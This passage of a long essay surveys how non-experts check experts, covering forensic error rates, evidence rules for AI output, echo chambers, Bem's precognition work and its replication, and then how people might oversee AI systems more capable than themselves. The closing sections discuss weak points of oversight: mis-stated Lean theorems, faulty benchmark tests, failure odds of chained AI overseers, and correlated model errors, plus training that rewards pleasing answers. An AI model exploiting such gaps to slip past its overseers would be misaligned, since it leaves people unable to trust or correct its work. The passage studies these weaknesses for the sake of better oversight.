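The confidence bound also assumes that every comparison is equally likely to go wrong, which was clearly false. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 mistakes. Those five wrongly identified about 40% of their pairs from different guns, while the other 213 did so about once in a thousand, so the average of 1% describes neither group. A defendant can't learn from a study of volunteers which sort of examiner handled his case. One solution, used by the Houston Forensic Science Center, is to slip test samples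 into ordinary casework so that examiners don't know when they are being tested.

A later study by the FBI and Ames Laboratory found false-positive rates below 1% for both bullets and cartridge cases, counting inconclusive answers in the total. It supplied some of the evidence PCAST had said was missing, but the dispute continued because examiners again called a large share of the comparisons between different guns inconclusive.

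### Who belongs to the scientific community

Whether a method is generally accepted depends on whose acceptance counts. In 1923 the Frye judges looked for acceptance among physiologists and psychologists, who worked in neighbouring fields. If they had considered only people who used the blood-pressure test, they would presumably have admitted Marston's evidence.

Later courts often relied on examiners' own opinions of their methods. In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, refused to let fingerprint examiners tell a jury that two prints matched. He thought that examiners, although respected professionals, were not a scientific community in Daubert's sense, so their acceptance of the method did not count. In March he changed his mind, reasoning that Kumho Tire covered technical as well as scientific knowledge and that he should not disregard fingerprint specialists' views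 just because they were technicians. His second reading of the law is defensible, but the Supreme Court had warned in Kumho Tire that a discipline's acceptance of its own methods proves little when the discipline is in doubt.

PCAST's members were leading scientists and engineers, none of whom practised forensic science. They treated pattern comparison as a kind of measurement that metrologists and statisticians could judge by their usual standards. The National District Attorneys Association accused them of usurping the role of the courts. The FBI complained that PCAST had overlooked relevant studies and had invented its own criteria for validity without showing that the scientific community accepted them. The Frye test requires similar acceptance for scientific evidence in court. Attorney General Loretta Lynch said that the Justice Department would not adopt the recommendations on admissibility.

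PCAST then invited everyone concerned to send it studies it had missed. The Justice Department replied that it had none to add. PCAST read what others sent and kept its main conclusions. In a longer statement in 2021, the department denied that pattern comparison belongs to metrology. It also denied that black-box studies meeting all of PCAST's criteria are the only way to validate a method or establish its error rates.

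Measuring how often firearms examiners are wrong requires testing them on samples with known answers, though PCAST's demand for two studies is a convention. Examiners can't learn their error rate from casework because they seldom find out the right answer, and a conviction is poor confirmation when their own testimony helped to produce it. Psychologists and statisticians know at least as much about such experiments as examiners do. But examiners are better placed to say which marks resemble real casework, and statisticians who had never examined a bullet could easily design an unrealistic test.

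The department's complaint about error rates is stronger, because five examiners made most of the mistakes, so a single rate can't describe every examiner. This is a reason to test each examiner more often. The FBI also helped run the study that disproved the claim of a zero error rate, which counts in the fingerprint community's favour.

### How the courts responded

Most judges continued to admit fingerprint and firearms evidence, but some restricted what examiners could say. In 2019 a judge in Washington, DC, let a firearms examiner testify only that a gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled four to three, in *Abruquah v. State*, that an examiner should not have told jurors without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The majority thought the studies supported testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent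 with that gun. The Justice Department rejected PCAST's conclusions, but its rules for testimony now forbid its examiners to claim that their method is infallible or has a zero error rate.

Bite-mark evidence shows how precedent can preserve a mistake. In 1975 a California court admitted such evidence while acknowledging that there was no established science of identifying people by their bites. It reasoned that jurors could look at the photographs and models for themselves. Courts elsewhere then cited that decision, and one another, when they admitted more of it. Judges have good reasons to follow precedent on questions of law, because people need to know what the law is, but rulings that rely on an earlier ruling add little evidence that the method works.

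Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had treated these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. Federal judges could thus admit doubtful testimony without ruling on its reliability and leave jurors to find its faults, though jurors were no better equipped to do so.

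An amendment that took effect in December 2023 requires the side offering an expert to first show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. The expert's opinion, as well as the work behind it, must reflect a reliable application of the method. In its note on the amendment, the drafting committee told forensic experts to avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and said judges should get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. The amendment applies only in federal courts, but state courts try most criminal cases. Some states have copied it, while others, including California and New York, still use versions of the Frye test.

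### Evidence from machines

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so if an expert relies on software, the judge can ask whether the software is reliable. It is less clear what happens when a police officer runs a face-recognition program and tells the jury whom it identified. Furman, a federal judge who chairs the advisory committee, says such a witness merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces a more extreme example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, in which no rule of evidence squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

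The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The side offering a machine's output would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if a human expert would have to meet them to give the same opinion. According to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted eight to one in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The first draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of simple instruments such as thermometers and scales.

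The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, feared that the rule would hinder the use of routine location data and surveillance footage. Others worried about the cost of technical experts, since a poor defendant could not match an opponent's spending on them. A few thought there was not yet a problem to solve, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that people were already presenting machine-generated evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

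The committee rewrote the proposal in May 2026 to cover only artificial intelligence. In the new draft, the side offering the evidence must give advance notice and must ordinarily bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether anyone has validated it in circumstances like those of the case. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges should usually exclude the evidence, but an expert could still get it admitted by describing how developers trained the system and showing from validation studies that it seldom errs. PCAST wanted similar evidence from firearms examiners, who often can't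 say exactly why two marks look alike to them.

A machine can't answer questions in court. Furman says the rule against hearsay, which keeps out most second-hand statements, probably doesn't help, because its purpose is to make people available for cross-examination. Bellin disagrees and proposes hearsay law as the solution.

The committee asked to hear from technical experts before sending the new draft out for comment. They met on 15 October 2026 and, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

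## Isolated fields, imitated standards and the case against lay checking

Researchers can test firearms examiners because they know which gun fired each bullet. In some fields, though, outsiders can't recognise a right answer. Someone with no feeling for free jazz, for example, can't tell a great solo from a poor one. He could ask a critic, but he doesn't know which critics judge it well.

### Cognitive islands

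In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if people must already be competent in it to recognise competence in others. Such a field is "subtle", because it has no test whose result an ordinary adult could read. It is also isolated, because no field with such a test depends on it.

Particle physics is subtle, in that few outsiders can judge a paper about quarks, but it isn't isolated, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this kind of check indirect calibration. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are the fields most likely to be islands, meaning both subtle and isolated, since an immoral person wouldn't recognise good moral advice and no other field seems to depend on the judgements of jazz critics. He suspects the same of philosophy and perhaps macroeconomics,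 but doesn't try to prove it for any field.

Isolation is a matter of degree. Nguyen cites the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who blames the mortgage crash partly on how hard it was for outsiders to check high-end finance. Millgram thinks every academic discipline is at least subtle. He points to university deans, who can't judge job candidates outside their own field and have to rely on the department that wants to hire the candidates.

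### How a bad first choice reinforces itself

On an island, people have to use their own judgement to decide whose judgement to trust. Suppose somebody answers yes-or-no moral questions correctly with probability *q*, an adviser answers them correctly with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree with probability

$$qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

In this invented example, a good adviser is right 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. A person who is right 60% of the time agrees with the good adviser on 58% of questions and with the bad one on 46%, so he will tend to choose the good one. A person who is right only 40% of the time agrees with the good adviser on 42% and with the bad one on 54%. If he defers to the bad adviser, he will be right 30% of the time, and good advisers will then look even worse to him.

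Nguyen describes a runaway echo chamber, which can develop when people rely on advisers to correct their beliefs, use those same beliefs to choose the advisers, and have no independent way to discover a mistake. This can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. For example, someone who conscientiously consults five advisers may only become more confident in the error that led him to choose them.

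Other echo chambers have different causes. Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella studied conservative American broadcasters who taught their audiences to distrust other sources. Many of the broadcasters' claims were about subjects such as medicine and the climate, which aren't isolated fields, so Nguyen thinks the claims persisted for another reason, such as a preference for comfortable beliefs.

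### What people on an island can still do

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that moral experts are useless, because novices can't identify them and experts don't need them. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete novice about morality, and that experts often need help. For example, someone who knows he misjudges jokes about race can ask a friend who shows good sense on moral questions that he can judge for himself.

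People can also discover that somebody is better at a subject than they are. A student who repeatedly accepts a supervisor's objections after reflection has reason to think that the supervisor understands the subject better. But this works only for students whose judgement is already fairly good. Grundmann rejects teaching ability as a sign of expertise because people have successfully taught astrology, phrenology and alchemy. A phrenologist's pupil might also have felt that his teacher was correcting his naive ideas.

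These methods can't settle public disputes in an isolated field, because people with different moral outlooks will choose different experts. Listening to everyone equally doesn't seem to help either. Nguyen describes computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which this led people towards the truth only if the more confident people were also more often right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched.

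Outsiders can test experts' consistency even in an isolated field, a possibility Nguyen doesn't discuss. In 2008 Robert Hodgson, a retired oceanographer who owned a winery, reported that he had served judges at the California State Fair the same wine three times without telling them. Only about a tenth of the judges kept their scores for it within a single medal category. People without a trained palate can see that this is a problem. However, a consistent judge could still have poor taste, so passing the test would show much less than failing it.

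### Bem's precognition experiments

A field can also pass tests that outsiders understand and still be wrong. In 2011 Daryl Bem, a respected social psychologist at Cornell University, published *Feeling the Future* in a leading psychology journal. The paper's nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, seemed to show that future events can influence people.

In the first experiment, 100 students saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the position at random after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. They did no better than chance with other pictures. In another experiment, students took a memory test and then practised some of the words. They had apparently remembered more of the words they would later practise. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically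 significant results.

Bem's work would have passed many of the checks that outsiders can make. He had excellent credentials, his article had passed peer review, and he used the kind of statistics that psychologists used every day. Nobody could have leaked the position of the picture to the students, because the computer chose it only after they had guessed. He also offered his software to anyone who wanted to repeat the work. The best warning came from a neighbouring field, since physicists know of no way for a picture to affect a guess made before the computer chose its position.

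If each experiment had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least eight successes in nine would be about 1 in 3 billion. But at the 60% false-positive rate that Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn found in their simulations of flexible analysis, the chance is

$$9(0.6)^8(0.4) + (0.6)^9 \approx 0.07$$

or 1 in 14. Nobody knows what the rate was in Bem's experiments, but his article contained a hint of this flexibility. He had changed the mix of pictures in the first experiment after 40 students had taken part. In 2017 he told the journalist Daniel Engber that he had used data to persuade people and had never really worried about whether his results would replicate.

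Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Chris French repeated one of the memory experiments three times, with 50 people each time, and found no effect. Bem's journal refused to consider their paper because it didn't publish replications. In 2012 it did publish a larger set, in which Jeff Galak and three colleagues ran seven experiments with 3,289 people and again found no effect. Bem and his supporters then combined the results of 90 experiments and reported a small but highly significant effect. Combining studies is a respectable method too, but if the original studies are biased, the combined result will usually be biased as well.

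### The Transparent Psi Project

Zoltan Kekecs and a large group of colleagues tried to settle the matter by repeating Bem's first experiment. Before they collected any data, a panel of believers and sceptics agreed on the design and on how to interpret the results. The project's software sent the data to a public archive as they came in, so nobody could secretly leave out a day's unfavourable results. Outside auditors monitored the work, and experimenters filmed practice sessions to show that they were following the procedure.

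The group published the results in 2023. Ten laboratories tested about 2,100 people, who made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures and were right 49.89% of the time. With that many guesses, the margin of error is about half a percentage point, which rules out a true rate of 53.1%, the figure Bem got from about 1,560 guesses.

Outsiders who trusted neither side could see that both had accepted the test before knowing the result, which makes later excuses less convincing. The public archive also makes it harder to accuse the experimenters of inventing data. The result still doesn't prove that precognition is impossible.

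The case taught other fields about their own methods. Allan Crossman has called parapsychology the control group for science. If precognition doesn't exist, parapsychology's positive results show that ordinary research practices can produce such results without a real effect. Eight successes in nine experiments are then much weaker evidence than most psychologists had assumed, even for a sensible hypothesis. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues made this argument in the same issue as Bem's article. Many journals now offer to accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results.

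### Experts with aims of their own

Bem apparently believed what he published, but an expert can also mislead people on purpose. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero examines what he calls strategic expertise contexts, in which one person knows much more than the other, both know it, and their interests differ enough to give the less informed person some reason for doubt. Examples include a mechanic recommending a repair and a doctor explaining why an operation went badly. Philosophers who write about testimony usually start with simpler cases, such as a stranger giving directions, but Guerrero suspects strategic cases may be more common.

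Guerrero separates four questions that outsiders often confuse: whether someone is an expert, whether she is a better expert than a rival, whether she believes what she is saying, and whether this particular statement is likely to be true. A medical degree is some evidence that someone is an expert but hardly any that she believes what she is saying. Disclosing an interest often helps little, since patients already know that surgeons earn money from operations. Guerrero thinks outsiders ideally need a record of successes that they can see for themselves and a record of honest dealing, but they can seldom find both.

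One remedy is to give experts a stake in being right. In the late 1990s, when people feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000, the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines were to be in the air at midnight. A stake only works if the outcome is easy to see, and tying it to a badly chosen target can make things worse. For example, executives whose pay depends on the share price have committed fraud to raise it.

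Guerrero also proposes a public database of experts, with their credentials, past successes and any evidence of dishonesty. Courts and journalists could draw names from it at random. If 30 of a field's 1,000 members reject a claim, someone who can choose his own witnesses could easily present five of them. Five experts drawn at random would include no dissenters 86% of the time. But a random draw doesn't protect against a bias shared by the whole field, as Guerrero admits, and somebody has to decide who gets into the database.

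### Levy's case against the criteria

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that philosophers should stop trying to give novices criteria for choosing between experts. He accepts that criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's separate good experts from bad ones, but thinks novices can't apply them well unless they already trust the right people.

To weigh agreement among experts, for example, a novice has to know how independent they are of one another. Scientists depend on each other, and usually should. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and ignores some lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. The right amount of deference varies by field, so Levy thinks it takes a specialist to distinguish healthy dependence from groupthink. Climate sceptics accuse climatologists of groupthink, and a novice can't answer them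 just by citing how many climatologists agree.

Track records are also hard for novices to judge. If new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit them, but not that the car needed them. Experts may also disagree about what happened. Researchers have linked the recession that began in 2008 to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths, yet other evidence suggests that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Levy concludes that novices have little hope of judging which predictions about the harm done by COVID lockdowns were right. He accepts that some track records are easy to read, but says that people have usually already used those to settle the dispute.

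In the disputes that last, both sides have credentials and interests. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped those who cast doubt on climate science. Mainstream scientists want grants and prestige too. People often reply that anyone who refuted the consensus would become famous. Levy answers that a refutation would take years of work with many collaborators, and the pressure to conform could stop that work from starting.

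He compares novices who apply the criteria to experts who pass judgment on fields outside their own. If a physicist's opinions about epidemiology are unreliable, a novice's choice between epidemiologists should be at least as unreliable.

Levy thinks that people who check credentials are extending trust they already have, for instance from a university to its graduates. Viewers of Fox News and readers of the *New York Times* both do this, and Levy doesn't think either group reasons worse. They reach different conclusions because they started by trusting different institutions. This resembles Nguyen's trap, but Levy finds it in ordinary sciences, which are not islands.

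Levy proposes changing people's surroundings so that the signs of trustworthiness match reliability more closely. For example, reliable news sources would reach more people, and widely trusted institutions would endorse well-tested claims. When trade grew too large to rely on personal reputation, societies replaced it with trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules, and Levy thinks knowledge now needs something similar. He admits that this will be hard without giving governments or companies too much power.

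### Disputes the public can't settle

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also doubts that the public can judge between experts. During the COVID pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended vaccinating children aged 12 to 15. The British government's vaccine committee did not, because it was uncertain about safety. Watson says that when qualified experts disagree like this, everyone else should suspend judgement.

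A few days later, the British government authorised the vaccine anyway, citing school disruption and children's mental health. Watson points out that this was a different sort of disagreement, because the government was weighing medical risks against other concerns. Outsiders therefore need to find out whether two groups of experts are answering the same question.

Watson replies to three ethicists who argued that experts need the public's trust to have authority, and can earn it by being open about uncertainty. He thinks openness can backfire. When emails between climate scientists at the University of East Anglia became public, many readers mistook normal scientific practice for misconduct. He also borrows an example from Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied gravitational-wave physicists. In 1995, environmental groups persuaded Shell not to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil installation,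 and the company dismantled it on land. Everyone involved later accepted that sinking it would have done less environmental damage.

Suspending judgement is reasonable when experts really are divided, but parents still had to decide whether to vaccinate their children. Also, if people suspended judgement whenever someone with a doctorate objected, a company could delay regulation by funding a few dissenters. Watson would count only disagreement among genuine experts, but outsiders would then have to work out who those are.

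### Replies to the sceptics

Goldman's criteria can catch some mistakes, though he never claimed that they were easy to use or guaranteed the right answer. Suppose 100 false claims appear and a quick look at credentials exposes 90 of them. The supporters of the other ten have credentials as good as their opponents', so comparing credentials doesn't help. Those ten are the ones that people go on arguing about, and Levy is right about them. But someone who has just come across a claim doesn't know which kind it is, so it is worth spending a few minutes to find out.

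Grundmann shares many of the sceptics' doubts. He gives debating skill little weight and thinks track records are useful mainly in sciences that make predictions. He prefers to rely on agreement among experts, but laypeople must first know who the experts are. He suggests they start with the people whom the scientific community has accepted as members. When that community works properly, it selects for training and talent, stays open to different views, and rewards rigour and competition. Laypeople can then accept what its members agree on. They should withdraw their trust if they learn that the community has broken its own rules, as happened with race theory in Nazi Germany and Lysenko's biology in the Soviet Union.

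On this approach, Bem was an expert, but outsiders should have rejected precognition because most scientists did. The result is less certain for parapsychology as a field. The Parapsychological Association has been affiliated with the American Association for the Advancement of Science since 1969, so the answer may depend on whether outsiders count the views of parapsychologists or of scientists in general.

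Levy could reply that Grundmann is simply extending his trust in science, which won't help anyone who doesn't share it. That is largely true, but such a person can still check some of Grundmann's conditions. For example, they don't need to know genetics to discover that the Soviet authorities imprisoned Lysenko's opponents.

Watson also recommends that outsiders form relationships with experts in related fields, who can help them decide how much to trust a specialist. This is the same as consulting neighbouring fields, except that the outsider has to know a suitable expert, and there may be none for one of Nguyen's islands.

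Levy's claim that people would already have used a helpful track record is his weakest point, because often nobody has done the test needed to establish one. Hospitals had adopted therapeutic touch before Emily Rosa's test, and courts had accepted fingerprint evidence for decades before the FBI's error-rate study.

### Which checks survive

Levy's argument is about judging experts, and has much less force against checks on their work.

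| Check | How much of it survives |
|---|---|
| Who argues better | Very little, because a well-prepared debater can imitate an expert |
| Credentials and interests | Enough to expose crude frauds, but little when both sides are well qualified |
| Agreement among experts | Some, since outsiders can still notice shared data or copied mistakes |
| Arithmetic and logic | Nearly all, if the outsider understands where the numbers came from |
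| Predictions with plain outcomes | Nearly all, in the fields that make them |
| Blind tests and replications | Most, if the outsider can trust the people who ran them |

Levy's point about trust matters most for the last row. Few outsiders can run a replication themselves, and anyone who dislikes the result can say that the researchers made it up. The Transparent Psi Project reduced the trust required by involving both sides and publishing its data immediately, but most replications don't do as much.

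Levy concedes that outsiders may reasonably doubt a field's experts when the field has a bad track record. His argument is therefore weaker against someone judging a whole community than against someone choosing between two of its members. But outsiders can only judge a field this way if someone has measured its track record, and in most fields nobody has.

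## Which checks carry over to AI systems more capable than their overseers

Experts who oversee an AI system can be in the same position as outsiders, even in their own field. A mathematician given a 100-page proof by an AI system, or a programmer given 5,000 lines of code, may have no practical way to tell whether the work is right. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Most of these methods resemble a check that outsiders already use on specialists.

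| Check on specialists | Closest equivalent for an AI system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Machine-checked proofs and software tests | The formal statement or the test may be wrong |
| Neighbouring fields | A chain of AI overseers, each judging a slightly more capable system | One failure can mislead every later link |
| Agreement | Several models giving the same answer | Models share mistakes |
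| Credentials and interests | Benchmark scores, and what training rewarded | Training may reward answers that merely please people |
| Track record | Scores on questions with known answers | Other questions may be different |
| Replication | A new run, or another system, repeating the work | Both may go wrong in the same way |

In some ways an AI system is easier to check than a profession. An overseer can ask it the same question a thousand times, control what each copy sees, and mix in questions whose answers people already know, which nobody can do with all the world's geologists. But a profession changes slowly, so its record over the last 20 years is a fair guide to next year. AI companies replace their best systems every few months, and a new system may not share its predecessor's strengths.

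### What Lean verifies

Mathematicians have the strongest version of the first check. Lean is a programming language in which they can write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A person or an AI system may find the proof by any method, including trial and error. A small program called the kernel accepts the finished proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, the declared axioms and results that the kernel has already accepted. A reader doesn't have to trust the author or follow the argument.

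In Lean, authors can write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't finished, and *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a project can compile even when its central theorem depends on such a gap. An author could also add an unproved claim as an axiom. Both are easy to catch because Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any "sorry", and someone with very little mathematics could learn to run it.

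### Whether Lean proved the claim in the headline

The kernel has no access to the paper, so it can't check whether the formal statement has the same meaning as the paper's claim. Somebody has to compare the two, and small differences can matter a great deal.

Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, describe a project that formalised a result about sequences of random steps, such as a gambler's gains and losses in a fair game. Write $X_k$ for the gain at step *k* and $\mathcal{F}_k$ for everything the gambler knows just before it. In a fair game, the expected gain given that knowledge is zero. An early version of the Lean code mistakenly required $X_k$ to be part of what the gambler already knew. But the expected value of a known quantity is the quantity itself, so

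$$X_k = \mathbb{E}[X_k \mid \mathcal{F}_k] = 0$$

The theorem therefore covered only games in which nobody won or lost anything. The kernel could accept a proof of it because the theorem was true. A developer later corrected the condition and labelled the change a fix for "vacuity".

A suspiciously easy proof is one warning of this kind of mistake. If a major theorem from a leading journal has a three-line proof in Lean, the formal statement is probably wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes its researchers' instructions to an AI auditor, which were to compare each formal statement with the published paper and look for a simple proof or disproof.

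Another example comes from a large collection of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI has published. One manuscript claims that there is a two-dimensional shape, built from points, edges and triangles, with a certain combination of properties. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corresponding Lean theorem does not require the shape to be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges this in its notes on the project. But a reader who saw only the theorem would not notice, because its statement is just "main : MainStatement", and the meaning of MainStatement depends on definitions elsewhere in the project.

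Shen and colleagues wrote a program that starts from a theorem and collects the definitions that affect its meaning, leaving out the proofs. For this theorem it kept 24 of 4,550 declarations. A mathematician could read those 24 in a reasonable time, so Lean is useful even when nobody can follow the whole proof. Reading them requires knowing the subject, so an outsider has to rely on the mathematician for this step.

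The same gap can appear in the middle of a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares one estimate in the paper with the Lean theorem cited for it. The paper's estimate requires four additional derivatives of a certain quantity, but the Lean version requires five, so the Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's claim. The result still holds if the final Lean theorem states the problem correctly and its proof passes. But a mathematician who learned the argument from the paper might learn a step that nobody had checked.

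### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. Its August release had ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that only about 42% of the main results in the October release had one. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

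OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing 722. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said its own audit had found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Lean, a proof checker, is designed to catch such errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

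Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but mostly because so little had been checked in a day. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

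Some of OpenAI's proofs are hard to check by reading. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. The Lean proofs can also be hard to read, so they may show that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured the proofs from 96 of OpenAI's projects and found that 40% were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Lean's main library, which is mostly human-written.

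Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* gives the number attempted as roughly 4,000. The failures matter a lot when judging a manuscript, unless it has a sound Lean proof of the right statement. Suppose, for illustration, that a model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the rest. Of its 374 apparent solutions, 80% would be correct. If it produced convincing wrong proofs for 5% of the rest, only 62% would be correct, though each manuscript might look just as good. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself. If so, its success rate is less informative, since it may have tended to pose questions it could answer.

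Lean, a program that checks proofs, can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, had marked them as open because he didn't know of a solution. In a case like this, a non-mathematician would do better to ask Bloom than to check the proofs.

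### When the tests are wrong

Most work has no equivalent of Lean's kernel, so overseers often rely on tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system changes the code to fix each problem, and its fix counts if it passes automatic tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after paying programmers to remove bad problems from an earlier version.

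In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a programmer who solved everything correctly could have scored as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Since some tests required details that nobody could have worked out from the problem, a score close to 100% might be a sign that a model remembered the answers.

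Faulty tests cause a larger share of a system's recorded failures as the system improves. Suppose 16% of tests reject every correct solution. If a system correctly solves 30% of the problems, faulty tests cause about 6% of its recorded failures, and an overseer who blames the system will usually be right. If it correctly solves 95%, they cause about 75%. An overseer less capable than the system may not be able to tell whether the test or the system is wrong, since the official answer and the system's answer both look reasonable.

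A wrong program can also pass the tests, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. This is probably the more dangerous mistake, and an audit of failed problems would miss it.

### Chains of overseers

AI researchers have proposed supervising very capable systems through a chain of checks that resembles Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods of scientists. People first check a system only slightly more capable than themselves. If they come to trust it, they use it to check a stronger system, which then checks an even stronger one.

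Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight. They treat each check as a game between an overseer and a more capable system, and rate the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

so a gap of 400 points leaves the weaker player about a 9% chance. In their model, skill at an oversight game rises with general capability, but it is flat among systems too weak to play at all and among those that have reached the game's ceiling. They first tested this on a version of the game Nim, then applied it to four oversight games: debate, the party game Mafia, a game about backdoors hidden in code, and one called Wargames. In their numerical examples, chains succeeded less than 52% of the time when the final system was 400 points above the first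 overseer, and less often for stronger systems.

Adding links makes each check easier but creates more opportunities to fail. As an invented example, suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and the game gives every overseer a 400-point advantage, perhaps because flaws are easier to spot than to hide. If the links are evenly spaced and fail independently, and one failure ruins the chain, the chances are:

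| Links | Chance that each check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four links works best here, but it still fails two times in three. Without the 400-point advantage, every extra link would lower the chance of success. So a chain helps only if the overseer's task is easier than the task of the system it checks. That may be true of finding a bug in a program, but it is less clearly true of judging a long plan.

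An overseer in Polanyi's chain has colleagues who can notice his mistakes. If an AI overseer wrongly approves a system, that system goes on to judge the next one. AI overseers are also unlikely to fail independently when the same company has built them all in much the same way.

### When several models agree

Asking several AI systems the same question is easy, so overseers will probably do it often. Agreement among a thousand copies of one model is little better as evidence than agreement among Goldman's blind followers, even if no copy sees another's answer, because all the copies came from the same training. Agreement among different models is better evidence, but two studies from 2025 suggest that the models are far from independent.

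In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share mistakes. So did the more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

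Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they err independently and pick wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time. An answer they agree on is then right only 91% of the time. Agreement is still useful, but the error rate is more than four times as high among the answers an overseer would feel safest accepting.

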